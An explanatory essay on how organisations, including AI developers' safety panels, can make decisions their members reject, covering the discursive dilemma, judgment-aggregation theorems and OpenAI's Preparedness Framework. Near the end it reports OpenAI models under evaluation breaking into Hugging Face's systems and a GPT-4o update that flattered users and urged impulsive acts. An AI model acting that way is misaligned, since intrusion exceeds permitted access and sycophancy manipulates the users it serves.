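# Whether organisations can pursue what their members reject, and what this means for safety decisions at AI developers

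## What it means for an organisation to act against its members

Companies, courts and committees make decisions collectively, and usually at least some of the people involved agree with the result. Philosophers and legal scholars have studied cases in which an organisation chooses a course of action and carries it out even though most or all of its members think it is wrong. Such cases matter for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because a small number of companies decide internally which AI systems to build, when to release them and what safeguards to use.

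Suppose a company has trained a new AI model, and its rules require a three-person safety panel to review every model before release. All three members conclude that this model should not be released. Two weeks later, the company releases it. Auditors check the records and find no breach of the rules: the panel met, the secretary recorded its findings, and the manager with authority to approve the release approved it.

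This could have happened in several different ways. The panel may have voted separately on each safety criterion and passed the model on all of them, because each member objected to a different one. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) describes a court that votes this way and reaches a verdict that every judge rejects. The panel may have had only an advisory role, so its opposition was recorded but someone else made the decision. Each member may have thought the other two supported the release and kept quiet at the meeting. The executives may also have wanted a delay but feared that a rival would exploit it. Or the chief executive may have read the objections and overruled them. It matters which of these happened, because a remedy for one may not work for another. For example, a veto for the panel would have stopped the chief executive, but it would do little if members don't speak up.

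### How many members disagree

Organisations obviously act against some of their members, since any vote that isn't unanimous has a losing side. Acting against a majority needs more explanation, but often only a little more, because a board or chief executive may hold the power to decide. The strongest claim is that an organisation can act against every one of its members. This seems impossible at first, because no member would want what the organisation does.

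The same differences in number matter in a philosophical debate about group belief. Summativists hold that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to members of the group. Graf, in *Permissive Divergence*, describes how they disagree about which members, and how many, must hold the belief. Conservative summativists require every member to hold it. Liberal summativists accept a majority or, in some organisations, a single influential person such as the chief executive. Both require at least one member to hold the belief. A case in which most members disagree does not refute the liberal version, because the chief executive may still hold the belief. Refuting the minimum condition requires a case in which the group holds a belief that no member holds. Philosophers call an argument from such a case a divergence argument.

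Graf writes about beliefs, and releasing a model is an act, so the parallel is not exact, but the point about numbers still applies. If a company releases a model that nine tenths of its staff think unsafe, the simplest explanation may be that the chief executive wanted the release. That can't be the explanation if the chief executive also opposed it.

### What it takes to reject a decision

People who say they oppose a release may mean different things. One engineer might prefer to launch a month later but find the planned date acceptable. Another might have studied the test results and concluded that the release is a mistake. A third might be ready to withhold a signature or use any veto the rules provide.

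Bodies that write technical standards have had to tell these attitudes apart in practice. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains how working group chairs can do this at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A chair who asks whether everyone is happy with option A will hear objections, then hear others when asking about option B, and may wrongly conclude that the group is deadlocked. Resnick advises asking instead who cannot live with option A, and why. People who merely prefer another option then tend not to object, and the remaining objections allege a defect that the group can examine.

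A judgement that the decision is wrong on the evidence is a stronger attitude than a preference, but it does not imply that anyone has misread the evidence. According to the view epistemologists call permissivism, two people can have the same evidence, reach different conclusions and both be rational, for instance because one cares more about finding truths and the other more about avoiding errors. Graf argues that the same can happen between a group and its members, since a group's charter or institutional function may give it standards that no member holds privately. For example, a company might conclude that a model is dangerous only after conclusive test results, while each person on its safety panel would reach that conclusion on weaker evidence. Graf acknowledges that permissivism is controversial, but if it is right, a difference between an organisation's judgement and its members'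 judgement need not mean that either has reasoned badly.

Many people who judge a decision wrong are never ready to block it. The Open Group's *Overcoming Challenges*, guidance from an industry consortium that develops technology standards, gives them ways to register disagreement without blocking. A delegate who has concerns about a motion but will let it pass can "declare reservations". A delegate with a serious disagreement can "stand aside", which does not stop the motion either, although colleagues often read it as a strong vote against. The guidance also describes a rule called unanimity minus two, under which a proposal passes unless at least three people object. The rule is meant for groups of about five to nine, where two objectors make up very roughly 20 to 40 per cent. In a panel of three, it would let one supporter prevail over two people who were fully prepared to block.

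The absence of a veto is therefore weak evidence of what members think. Resnick describes participants who still consider a proposal deeply flawed after a long discussion, but who have run out of energy and tell the others to do as they like. He calls this capitulation and warns chairs against mistaking it for agreement, because nobody has answered the objection. An observer who read only the minutes would probably count these people as supporters.

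### Who counts as a member

Suppose the company in the invented case has 900 staff, eight executives and seven directors, with no overlap. Six hundred staff, three executives and one director think the release is wrong, and everyone else is in favour. About two thirds of the whole company then oppose the release (604 of 915), while the board favours it by six to one. A headline saying the company "ignored its own people" would be accurate if "people" meant the staff, but not if it meant the directors.

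Theorists differ on who counts as a member. Graf reports a distinction between operative members, whose attitudes go into forming the group's attitude, and non-operative members, whose attitudes do not. If only operative members count, the 600 employees in the example are excluded, and conflict between an organisation and its members becomes much rarer by definition. List sorts the individuals who may share responsibility for a group's act by the part they played. Managers, officials and representatives enact it; directors, owners, shareholders and sometimes regulators authorise it; and founders and other designers shaped the organisation in which it came about. These categories include people, such as regulators, who would not ordinarily be called members of a company.

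Some organisations have no settled membership. Resnick gives this as one reason the IETF, which refers to participants rather than members, does not vote. Anyone may join a working group, so it is nearly impossible to say who would be entitled to vote. He also denies that counting the people on each side can establish consensus. In his account, five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus, because the test is whether the group has properly considered and answered the objections.

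For decisions inside a company, a broad definition of "member" is the most useful. A member is anyone who takes part in the organisation's decisions or work, whether as an employee, an executive or a director. Owners count only if they also have such a role, for example by running the company or sitting on its board, so a shareholder who only holds stock is not a member. Because the definition covers such different groups, any claim that a company acted against its members has to specify whether it means staff, executives or directors. In the invented case, the unanimous opposition of the three panel members shows that the company acted against its whole safety panel, but not whether it acted against most of its staff or its board.

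### Pursuing an outcome and foreseeing it

Organisations cause many things they do not aim at. List notes that collectives sometimes cause harm by accident and sometimes as a more or less predictable side effect of what they do. His examples of harm from collective action include the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which resulted from drilling by the oil company BP. BP was drilling to extract oil, and the spill was an unplanned setback to that work.

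One workable test of whether an organisation pursues an outcome is whether its plan would have failed, wholly or in part, without that outcome. A company that releases a model may expect a few customers to use it for fraud. The company would lose nothing it wanted if no fraud occurred, so it foresees the fraud but does not pursue it. By contrast, if the company halves the time for safety testing to meet a launch date, its plan depends on the shorter testing, so it has chosen that as a means, even if everyone involved regrets it.

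The distinction affects what members count as rejecting. An employee may deplore the fraud and still support the release because they think the benefits are larger. This employee agrees with the company about the decision, and both dislike one of its consequences. An employee who thinks the expected fraud makes the release wrong rejects the decision itself. Surveys and open letters can easily blur the two positions, because both employees would say yes if asked whether the risk worries them.

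### Divergence and ordinary failure

Divergence occurs when an organisation adopts and carries out a course that most or all of its members would reject if asked privately. Rejecting a course means at least judging it wrong. Preferring an alternative is not enough, since organisations often give people their second choice, but members need not be ready to block the course. The definition uses private answers because, as the Open Group points out, unanimity may result from coercion, fear or impatience with the debate.

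Whether a case counts as divergence also depends on whether the members reject a statement or the decision to make it. *Group belief*, an Oxford University Press essay on what it is for a group to believe something, describes two cases in which members reject only the statement. In the first, a philosophy department declares Jane Smith the best-qualified applicant to its graduate programme. None of its members believes this, but they all think she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. In the second, adapted from the history of Philip Morris, the directors of a tobacco company all accept that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, but because of the money at stake they jointly adopt the official position that it does neither. In both cases, every member willingly goes along with making the statement. If divergence is defined in terms of beliefs, the department may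 well be an example, while the essay uses the tobacco company to argue that such a group is lying rather than believing what it says. If divergence is defined in terms of decisions, neither case counts, because the people who made the decision wanted it.

An ordinary failure is a bad outcome that the organisation never chose and that results from lost information, a broken rule or poor work. List describes the sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that went down in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very bad safety standards and was sloppy from top to bottom. Everyone at the company would have rejected the sinking, but the company had not chosen it, so the wide gap between the outcome and what they wanted is not evidence of divergence. If managers had decided to sail with lower safety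 standards against the judgement of most of the staff, there would have been divergence over the standards, and the sinking would have been an unintended result of that decision.

### Safety decisions at AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Four of its safety decisions are of particular interest. The company decides whether to release a model, to whom and with which restrictions. It decides whether test results show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, that requires stronger safeguards. It also decides whether to pause training a model when something worrying turns up, and how much access to give outside evaluators, who test models independently of the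 people who built them. Developers publish some of the rules for these decisions in a safety framework, including which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards and who decides.

Divergence could look different in each of these decisions. A release is a distinct act with a date and usually a signature. A finding about a threshold is a judgement of fact, so members who reject it think it is false. Directors who privately share those doubts but announce the finding anyway, so that a launch can go ahead, resemble the tobacco board. Access for evaluators comes in degrees, so staff may welcome outside testing and still think that three days with an early version of the model is far too little. A pause is the hardest to classify, because training continues unless someone stops it. If executives considered a pause and rejected it, the company decided to continue, and whether this was divergence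 depends on what its members privately thought. If the warning never reached anyone with the power to order a pause, the company made no decision, and the continued training was an ordinary failure rather than divergence.

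## When votes on the reasons contradict the members' verdicts

An organisation can do something that every one of its members rejects, even though nobody overrules them and nobody keeps quiet. This can happen when a group votes on the reasons for a decision and lets the results determine the decision. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in 1986, using a contract dispute before three judges. In List's version, the law makes the defendant liable if and only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

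| Question | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | No | No |

Every judge thinks the defendant is not liable, because each answers no to a question and a single no clears him. But they say no to different questions, so each question gets a majority for yes. The defendant wins by three votes to none if the judges vote only on liability (the conclusion-based procedure), but loses if they vote on each question and derive the verdict from the answers (the premise-based procedure).

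Lawyers know this as the doctrinal paradox. *The theory of judgment aggregation*, a review by List (2009), traces the name to a 1992 paper by Kornhauser and a similar example to Vacca in 1921. The philosopher Philip Pettit prefers "discursive dilemma", because the problem can face any group that reasons together, with or without a legal doctrine. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that a group can make its conclusions follow from its reasons, or make each conclusion match what its members think, but can't be sure of doing both.

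A safety panel at an AI developer could end up in the same position. Suppose the company may release a model if and only if three premises are true: the model's dangerous capabilities are below the threshold, the safeguards hold, and monitoring catches the rest. Ana doubts the monitoring, Ben doubts the safeguards and Chloe doubts the capability tests. The panel votes on each premise separately. Each passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model, although all three members think the release is wrong. The members may still approve of the voting procedure, but the company's decision diverges from their judgement of the release.

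Voting on the reasons can also commit a group to more safety than its members want. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition wins two votes, so the premise-based procedure commits them to buying the protection.

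The outcome also depends on how the rule is worded. A framework that demands extra safeguards only above a capability threshold allows a release if either the model's capabilities are low or its safeguards hold. Suppose one of three panel members accepts only that the capabilities are low, another accepts only that the safeguards hold, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three would release the model, but each reason loses by two votes to one, so a vote on the reasons blocks the release. Pettit gives a similar legal example, in which a retrial requires either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession.

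### How often the conflict arises

Suppose each of the three panel members accepts each of the three premises with probability 0.7, independently of the other premises and the other members. A premise then wins a majority with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and all three premises win with probability 0.784³ = 0.482. Any given member accepts all three premises, and so supports the release, with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. At least two members do so with probability 0.272. Whenever two members support the release, their votes are enough to pass every premise, so the 0.482 includes all these cases. In the remaining 0.482 − 0.272 = 0.210, or about 21 per cent of all cases, the premise-based procedure approves a release that a majority of the panel rejects. These cases make up more than two fifths of the procedure's approvals.

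Approval against the wishes of all three members is much rarer. Every member must reject at least one premise, but a premise fails if more than one member rejects it. Each member must therefore reject exactly one premise, and no two members can reject the same one. There are six ways this can happen, each with probability 0.7⁶ × 0.3³, so the total probability is about 1.9 per cent.

If a conclusion rests on only two premises and a majority accepts each, the members cannot unanimously reject the conclusion, whatever the size of the group. Fewer than half the members reject each premise, so the objectors together are fewer than the whole group, and at least one member accepts both premises and supports the conclusion. With three premises, the three minorities can together include every member, so everyone can reject the conclusion even though each premise wins a majority.

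Larger groups make the majority version more common and the unanimous version rarer. In a panel of eleven with the same probabilities, the majority version occurs in about 65 per cent of cases, while the chance that all eleven members reject the release is below 1 per cent. In a very large group, about 70 per cent of members accept each premise but only about 34 per cent accept all three, so a conflict is almost certain. The same happens whenever the probability p that a member accepts a given premise is between 0.5 and about 0.79, the cube root of 0.5. A majority almost certainly accepts each premise if p is above 0.5, and the chance that a member accepts all three is less than one half if p is below 0.79.

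*The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List, 2005) identifies when the conflict becomes certain as a group grows and when it disappears. An earlier version, *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002), sets out the calculations for two premises. Its basic model assumes that members form their views independently and that each combination of views is as likely for one member as for any other. As the group grows, the chance of conflict approaches certainty if members are more likely than not to accept each premise but less likely than not to accept both. It approaches zero if they are more likely than not to reject one particular premise, or to accept both.

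Small differences in opinion can decide which of these happens. In one pair of List's examples, each member has a 20 per cent chance of accepting only the first premise and the same chance of accepting only the second. If the chance of accepting both is 49 per cent, the probability of conflict rises from 12 per cent with three members to 78 per cent with 1,501. If the chance of accepting both is 51 per cent, the probability of conflict starts at about the same level, climbs to over 40 per cent in groups of a few dozen, then falls to 22 per cent with 1,501 members.

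Longer checklists also make the conflict more likely. For k premises, the upper limit on p is the k-th root of 0.5, which is about 0.71 for two premises and 0.93 for ten. A member who accepts each of ten items with probability 0.9 rejects the list as a whole about 65 per cent of the time.

The figure of 21 per cent illustrates the mechanism. It does not estimate how often real safety panels would face the conflict, because members' judgements on the premises are unlikely to be independent. Members will tend to accept all three if they trust the company's testing team and reject all three if they don't. List points out that strong dependence makes the conflict much rarer, and that perfect dependence removes it. Panels of specialists may show the opposite pattern, with each member worried about one thing. List calculates a case with two premises in which a third of members accept both, a third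 accept only the first, a third accept only the second and hardly anyone rejects both. With three members, the probability of conflict is 22 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent if members accepted each premise just as often but independently. With 31 members, the probability in List's case rises to 91 per cent.

List's real-world example is a set of three environmental propositions on California's 1990 ballot. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker found that less than 6 per cent of the voters in their sample supported the exact combination that won, which was to accept two and reject the third. The voters did not contradict themselves collectively, because no further decision depended on that combination. If the ballot had also asked them to approve it as a package, a majority would probably have rejected it, contradicting the results on the separate propositions. List calls this evidence anecdotal.

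### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid this conflict while meeting a short list of conditions that seem natural given majority voting. Their proof covers groups of at least two people who judge at least two separate claims and the statement that both are true.

Three conditions concern how the rule treats the members' opinions. It must work for every combination of opinions, provided each member is consistent (universal domain). It must give every member the same weight, so that swapping two members' opinions changes nothing (anonymity). The group's answer to each question must depend only on what members think about that question, and the same pattern of support must produce the same answer on every question (systematicity).

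The other three conditions concern the group's answers. For each statement, the group must accept either the statement or its negation (completeness), but never both (consistency). It must also accept whatever follows from the statements it accepts (deductive closure). The theorem is that no rule satisfies all six conditions, so it covers two-thirds majorities and unanimity as well as simple majorities.

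The proof starts with a group of three. One member accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Two members accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "P and Q are not both true". Since each statement has two supporters, anonymity and systematicity require the group to give all three the same answer. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "not P", "not Q" and "both P and Q", which is also a contradiction. List and Pettit extend the argument to larger odd-numbered groups by adding pairs of members who cancel each other out, and they use a tie for even-numbered groups.

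Later authors found that relaxing one condition often helps little. According to List's review, Pauly and van Hees showed that if the rule no longer has to weigh members equally but must still meet the other conditions, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's judgements always become the group's. Others dropped completeness but kept deductive closure. For many sets of connected questions, and under conditions similar to the original ones, this leaves only oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what a fixed set of people all accept.

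### Ways out and what they cost

List and Pettit conclude that groups avoid the problem only by giving up one of the conditions. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because members vote on some questions and derive the answers to others. It also requires members to agree on which questions are the premises, and they may not. For example, someone who has used the model for a month may be surer that it is dangerous than of any single test result. This person would infer from the danger that one of the safeguards must be flawed.

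The conclusion-based procedure avoids that dispute but leaves the group without shared reasons. In the example, the panel would vote three to none to refuse the release but could not explain why, because for each criterion, a majority believes it is satisfied.

Groups can also rank the questions and answer them in order, taking the majority's answer to each unless earlier answers have already settled it. If Ana, Ben and Chloe start with capabilities, safeguards and monitoring, they must approve the release. If they start with the release, they reject it. If they then accept the capability tests and the safeguards, they must conclude that the monitoring is inadequate, although two of them think it works. If they leave the safeguards until last, they must conclude instead that the safeguards are inadequate. List's review notes that this dependence on order gives power to whoever sets the agenda.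 In this example, that person chooses both the decision and the official reason for it.

The premise-based procedure also rewards insincere voting. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so any member who foresees the result can stop the release by changing one sincere yes to a no. Ana trusts the safeguards, but if she votes against them, that premise fails. The company then holds the model back, as all three members want, but its records contain a false finding about the safeguards. List reports that a rule is safe from this kind of manipulation only if the group's answer to each question depends solely on members' answers to that question, a condition the premise-based procedure gives up.

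Pigozzi proposed a different method, which selects the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes to what members said. For the three panel members, it produces a tie between their own three sets of answers. All three sets include a verdict against release, so the panel holds the model back, but it still needs a way to choose which premise to record as false.

Requiring more than a simple majority prevents contradictions but leaves some questions open. With three premises and a conclusion, a group that accepts only what more than three quarters of its members accept will never contradict itself. A panel of three would have to be unanimous. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then agree that the release is wrong but have no common view on any of the premises.

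Finally, the group can delegate the decision to one person, which produces consistent positions if that person is consistent. List and Pettit suggest a milder version in which that person decides only when the votes contradict each other, and the others can appeal. They observe that company directors already have implicit authority to keep the company's positions coherent, subject to a shareholder revolt. Delegation removes the contradiction but makes it easier for the group to act against most of its members, since their views no longer determine the outcome.

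### Which procedure gets the right answer

A safety panel's decisions need to be correct as well as consistent. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz compared the two procedures for correctness, and List's working paper proves some of their results in another way and extends them. They assume that each premise is either true or false, that each member is more likely than not to judge each premise correctly, and that all these judgements are independent.

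Which procedure is better depends partly on whether a correct decision must rest on correct reasons. If the group must also judge every premise correctly, the premise-based procedure is always at least as good. If only the decision matters, the premise-based procedure is at least as good when all the premises are true, and the conclusion-based procedure is at least as good when any of them is false. This is because the conclusion-based procedure approves a release only if the same majority accepts every premise, while the premise-based procedure allows a different majority for each. The premise-based procedure therefore approves more safe models and more unsafe ones.

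The table gives the probability of release when each member judges each of three premises correctly with probability 0.7.

| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Three members, all premises true | 48% | 27% |
| Three members, one premise false | 13% | 6% |
| Eleven members, all premises true | 78% | 14% |
| Eleven members, one premise false | 7% | 0.2% |

List concludes that the premise-based procedure does better in a large class of cases, particularly if reasons matter. However, his comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and weighting them differently can change which procedure is better for safety decisions. Suppose half of the models that reach the panel are safe and each unsafe one fails on a single premise. With three members, the conclusion-based procedure is then better if releasing an unsafe model is more than about three times as bad as holding back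 a safe one. With eleven members, the threshold is about ten times. A company worried about catastrophic misuse could easily judge releasing an unsafe model to be worse than that, but a panel that held back 86 per cent of the safe models it saw would probably not keep its authority for long.

Another argument for the premise-based procedure does not depend on accuracy. Pettit and the legal scholar Bruce Chapman favour it because it commits the group to reasons it can state and defend in public. An outside evaluator can check a finding that the safeguards hold, but can do much less with a vote against release that comes without reasons.

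### Commitments made one at a time

Board members often support the same decision for different reasons, and then there are no agreed premises to vote on. Pettit accepts this but argues that a company that never votes on premises will still face the problem over time, because its earlier decisions act as premises for later ones.

His example is a political party whose members vote on one issue after another. In March a majority votes against raising taxes if the party wins power. In June a different majority votes to increase defence spending. In September the party has to decide whether to increase other spending too. Each member is consistent. One would pay for more defence by cutting other programmes, one would cut defence and spend more elsewhere, and one would raise taxes and spend more on both. A majority therefore favours more spending in September, and the party would be promising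 to spend more on everything without raising taxes.

According to Pettit, the party can't accept this, because it would become a laughing stock and could no longer claim to be serious about its purpose. It may occasionally revoke an earlier commitment, and he allows that a group might live with an inconsistency, openly or covertly. But a group that always dropped its commitments when they became inconvenient would have no credibility. He infers that any group with a lasting purpose must often let past decisions determine present ones, even against the current majority. He also uses this to argue that groups have minds, which needs separate treatment.

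The same problem could arise when a developer adopts a safety framework in steps. Suppose its three-person safety committee passes three rules in one year, each by two votes to one. In January it decides that any model scoring under 40 on an internal hacking test counts as below the capability threshold. In April it decides that a model below the threshold needs only standard safeguards. In July it decides that a model with the required safeguards can be released without another review. In October a new model scores 35 and has the standard safeguards. The three rules together allow its release, and the product team releases it.

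Each committee member voted against a different rule and, because of that rule, thinks this release is a mistake. None of them ever voted for the release. The counting argument from the court applies here too, so at least three separate commitments are needed to produce a result that every member rejects. The conflict is also harder to notice than in a single meeting, because the votes are months apart and no document lists them together. If two members leave in the summer, their successors inherit rules they never voted on.

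The committee could amend the framework in October, but Pettit's point about credibility applies to that too. A framework is supposed to bind the company even when it would prefer to do something else, such as launch when a rule requires a delay. If the committee changes a rule whenever a majority dislikes the result, outsiders have little reason to rely on the framework. A sensible compromise might be to make it easy to suspend a release that the rules allow and hard to permit one that they forbid, since wrongly suspending a release and wrongly permitting one are not equally harmful.

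### Whether real groups fit the theorem

Alexander and Morley object that real groups don't satisfy the axioms used in this line of work and don't have to. The first claim is hard to deny. Real committees violate anonymity because they have chairs, senior members and experts whose views count for more on their own subjects. They violate systematicity because they treat some questions as background to others. It also isn't obvious that they should satisfy these axioms, since a panel makes no mistake by giving its security engineer's views extra weight on security questions.

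List and Pettit concede part of this. They describe systematicity as the more controversial of their conditions, and they say that groups get by in practice by giving up at least one condition. On this reading, the theorem shows what a group will have to give up but does not predict what any particular group will do. Alexander and Morley's objection therefore counts against using the theorem to infer how organisations behave. It does not affect the court's table, which requires only a group that votes on reasons and three members with different doubts.

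Discussion might also remove the conflict before anyone votes. List's review describes one pattern of opinion that rules the conflict out. In this pattern, members can be lined up, for instance from most to least cautious, so that on every question all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every question, so the group is as consistent as that member.

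Ana, Ben and Chloe can't form such a line. Each is the only one to reject some premise, so whoever stands in the middle has a supporter of that premise on each side. Discussion might put them in order if it brought out a general disagreement about how much risk to take, but it might not if they were specialists who each defended a separate concern. List treats whether a group reaches enough agreement as an empirical question, and he and Pettit cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on how deliberating groups polarise as a reason for doubt.

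How discussion removes the conflict also matters. If Chloe convinces the others that the capability tests are unreliable, the company holds the model back for a reason all three share. But if the panel discusses the premises one at a time, each objector faces two colleagues who disagree, and each might give in. All three would then support the release, even if every objection had been sound.

### What remains when nobody votes

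AI developers rarely vote on whether to release a model or pause its training. Normally an executive or the board makes the final decision after advice from staff. The impossibility theorem does not apply to them directly, because a chief executive who decides alone already breaks one of its conditions. The probabilities for three-member votes don't apply either.

The effect of dividing a decision into parts does carry over. Suppose one team signs off on the capability tests, another on the safeguards and a third on the monitoring, and the release goes ahead once all three have signed. Each team judges only its own part. The capability team may be satisfied with its tests but think the safeguards are weak, while the safeguards team trusts its own work but doubts the tests. Both would sign honestly while opposing the release. It took three premises for everyone to oppose the result under majority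 voting, but two are enough with separate sign-offs.

Suppose again that each of three team leaders accepts each premise independently with probability 0.7. All three then sign off on their own premises in 34 per cent of cases. In slightly more than half of those cases, at least two of the leaders reject the release as a whole because they doubt a premise that another leader is responsible for. All three reject it in about 4.5 per cent of all cases, more than twice the figure for voting. The assumption of independence is as unrealistic here as before. A leader may also have good reason to defer to the team that knows a subject best, and a leader who does so no longer rejects the release.

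The problem of accumulated commitments can also arise without a vote, since a company can adopt rules that together require something nobody wants. An executive who decides alone may rely on a summary showing that most reviewers are satisfied on each criterion. Even if every line is accurate, the summary can fail to show that most reviewers oppose the release.

### Asking for the overall verdict as well

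A company can easily detect this kind of conflict by asking every reviewer for their view of each premise and whether, all things considered, it should release the model. Recording the answers by person shows whether the objections come from one group or are scattered across the panel. In a company with separate sign-offs, each team leader would answer the overall question as well as their own. For a framework adopted in steps, the committee would answer the overall question each time the rules are about to permit a release.

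The company still needs a rule for what to do when the two sets of answers conflict. It could release the model only if every premise passes and most reviewers also favour the release. If members reason consistently, this rule gives the same result as the conclusion-based procedure, because any majority that supports the release also accepts every premise. It therefore offers the same protection and causes the same delays. The company could instead treat a conflict as a reason to wait and test the disputed premises again, which adds delay only in those cases.

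Reviewers can give an insincere overall verdict, just as they can vote insincerely on a premise, but they no longer need to misstate a finding about the safeguards to record their opposition to the release. The extra question can also expose a gap in the checklist. If a reviewer accepts all three premises and still opposes the release, the company should ask what the checklist has left out.

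## How roles and decision rules produce a company's choice

A company can ask its reviewers for an overall verdict only if someone has the job of asking. Most jobs involve a narrower question. A tester finds out whether a model passes certain tests, a lawyer checks the contracts, and a manager makes sure the paperwork is complete. The company then applies its rules to these answers to reach a decision, which may be one that none of these people would have made.

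### French's internal decision structure

The philosopher Peter French called the arrangement of roles and rules that produces a company's choice its internal decision structure. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes the structure's two parts as an organisation chart and a set of rules for making corporate decisions. Together they combine the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation, and subordinate them to that decision.

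The organisation chart of a hypothetical AI developer gives Dana, the vice-president for product, authority over releases and places a testing lead, a lawyer and a launch manager below her. Under its rules, the company has decided to release a model once Dana signs a release form with reviews from all three attached. The three file their reviews, and Dana signs. Her place on the chart and the rule about the form make her signature the company's act as well as her own. If the lawyer had signed instead, or if Dana had signed without the reviews, the company would not have decided to release the model.

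The structure also separates the company's reasons from Dana's. She may have signed because she was about to go on holiday, but the form gives the company's reason as three satisfactory reviews. In French's view, the structure allows what these people did to be described also as something the corporation intended. He also argued that companies are moral agents, which is a separate and more disputed claim. The company acts if the right people perform the right steps, even if none of them wants the result.

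### Questions that leave out the decision itself

Suppose the testing lead has to report on a form whether the model scored below the company's limits on a list of dangerous tasks. The lawyer has to report whether the release would break a law or a contract, and the launch manager whether the servers can handle the traffic. Dana has to confirm that all three reviews are complete. All four have used the model for a week and noticed that it encourages people to stop taking their medication, which isn't on the list of tests. They all think the release is a mistake, but each answers their own question truthfully, and the company releases the model.

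The judges and safety panel members in the earlier examples disagreed about the premises. Here, all four people would agree on every answer, and all the answers are correct. Having everyone vote on every form would change nothing, because the forms leave out the reason for not releasing the model.

Companies have good reasons to give people narrow questions to answer. A lawyer may know little about medicine, and a company where anyone could stop a launch for any reason would rarely launch anything. Each of the four may also assume that a colleague is responsible for medical advice. That assumption is often sensible in a large company, and it causes trouble only when everyone makes it about the same problem.

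A company's choice also depends on its rule for what counts as a decision. Under one rule, a release goes ahead on Friday unless a reviewer submits a failed test. Under another, it goes ahead only if every reviewer writes that the company should release the model. The same four people with the same opinions would release the model under the first rule but not the second. Under the first rule, a reviewer who does nothing also counts as consenting, even if they were ill that week.

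### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI has put much of its decision structure in writing. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff test a model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group assesses whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can ask for more evidence or recommend release, a different form of release, or stronger safeguards.

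| Who | Power over a release |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation |
| Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk |
| Board of directors | Can review the decision, reverse it or require a different course |
| Other employees | Can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, and can report violations |

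OpenAI states that the chief executive can decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot "filibuster". Under these rules, the chief executive could approve a release even if every member opposed it, as in the invented case that opened this discussion. Only the board could then reverse the decision.

The group's view may also differ from its members' views. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions needed for the group. On this wording, the chair could recommend a release that most of the group opposed.

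The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that reaches the High capability threshold, for example by removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. But the person who makes the final decision also decides whether the safeguards meet that standard, so how much the requirement limits the company depends heavily on that person's judgement and on the board's willingness to intervene.

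This version of the framework dates from April 2025 and appears to have stayed in force through much of 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new document commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

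In July, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model called Astra as the company's first at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. It linked to OpenAI's announcement of the April 2025 version for the framework behind that designation.

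By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's safety committee. The 2025 framework requires the group to review every release the framework covers. The 2026 wording may not weaken that requirement, because it also applies to earlier stages of development, but it doesn't specify which of the additional decisions the group will see.

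Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own safety frameworks, and OpenAI's arrangement does not show who recommends, makes or can reverse a decision at either company.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The Preparedness Framework covers only a few kinds of severe harm, so many decisions about how a model behaves depend on other rules. One such decision went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and began to withdraw the update the following Monday.

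OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Staff ran automated tests of the model's personality and of abilities such as maths and coding. They also ran safety tests, mostly dealing with malicious users, that could block a release. Experts tried the model by hand in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the existing version (A/B testing).

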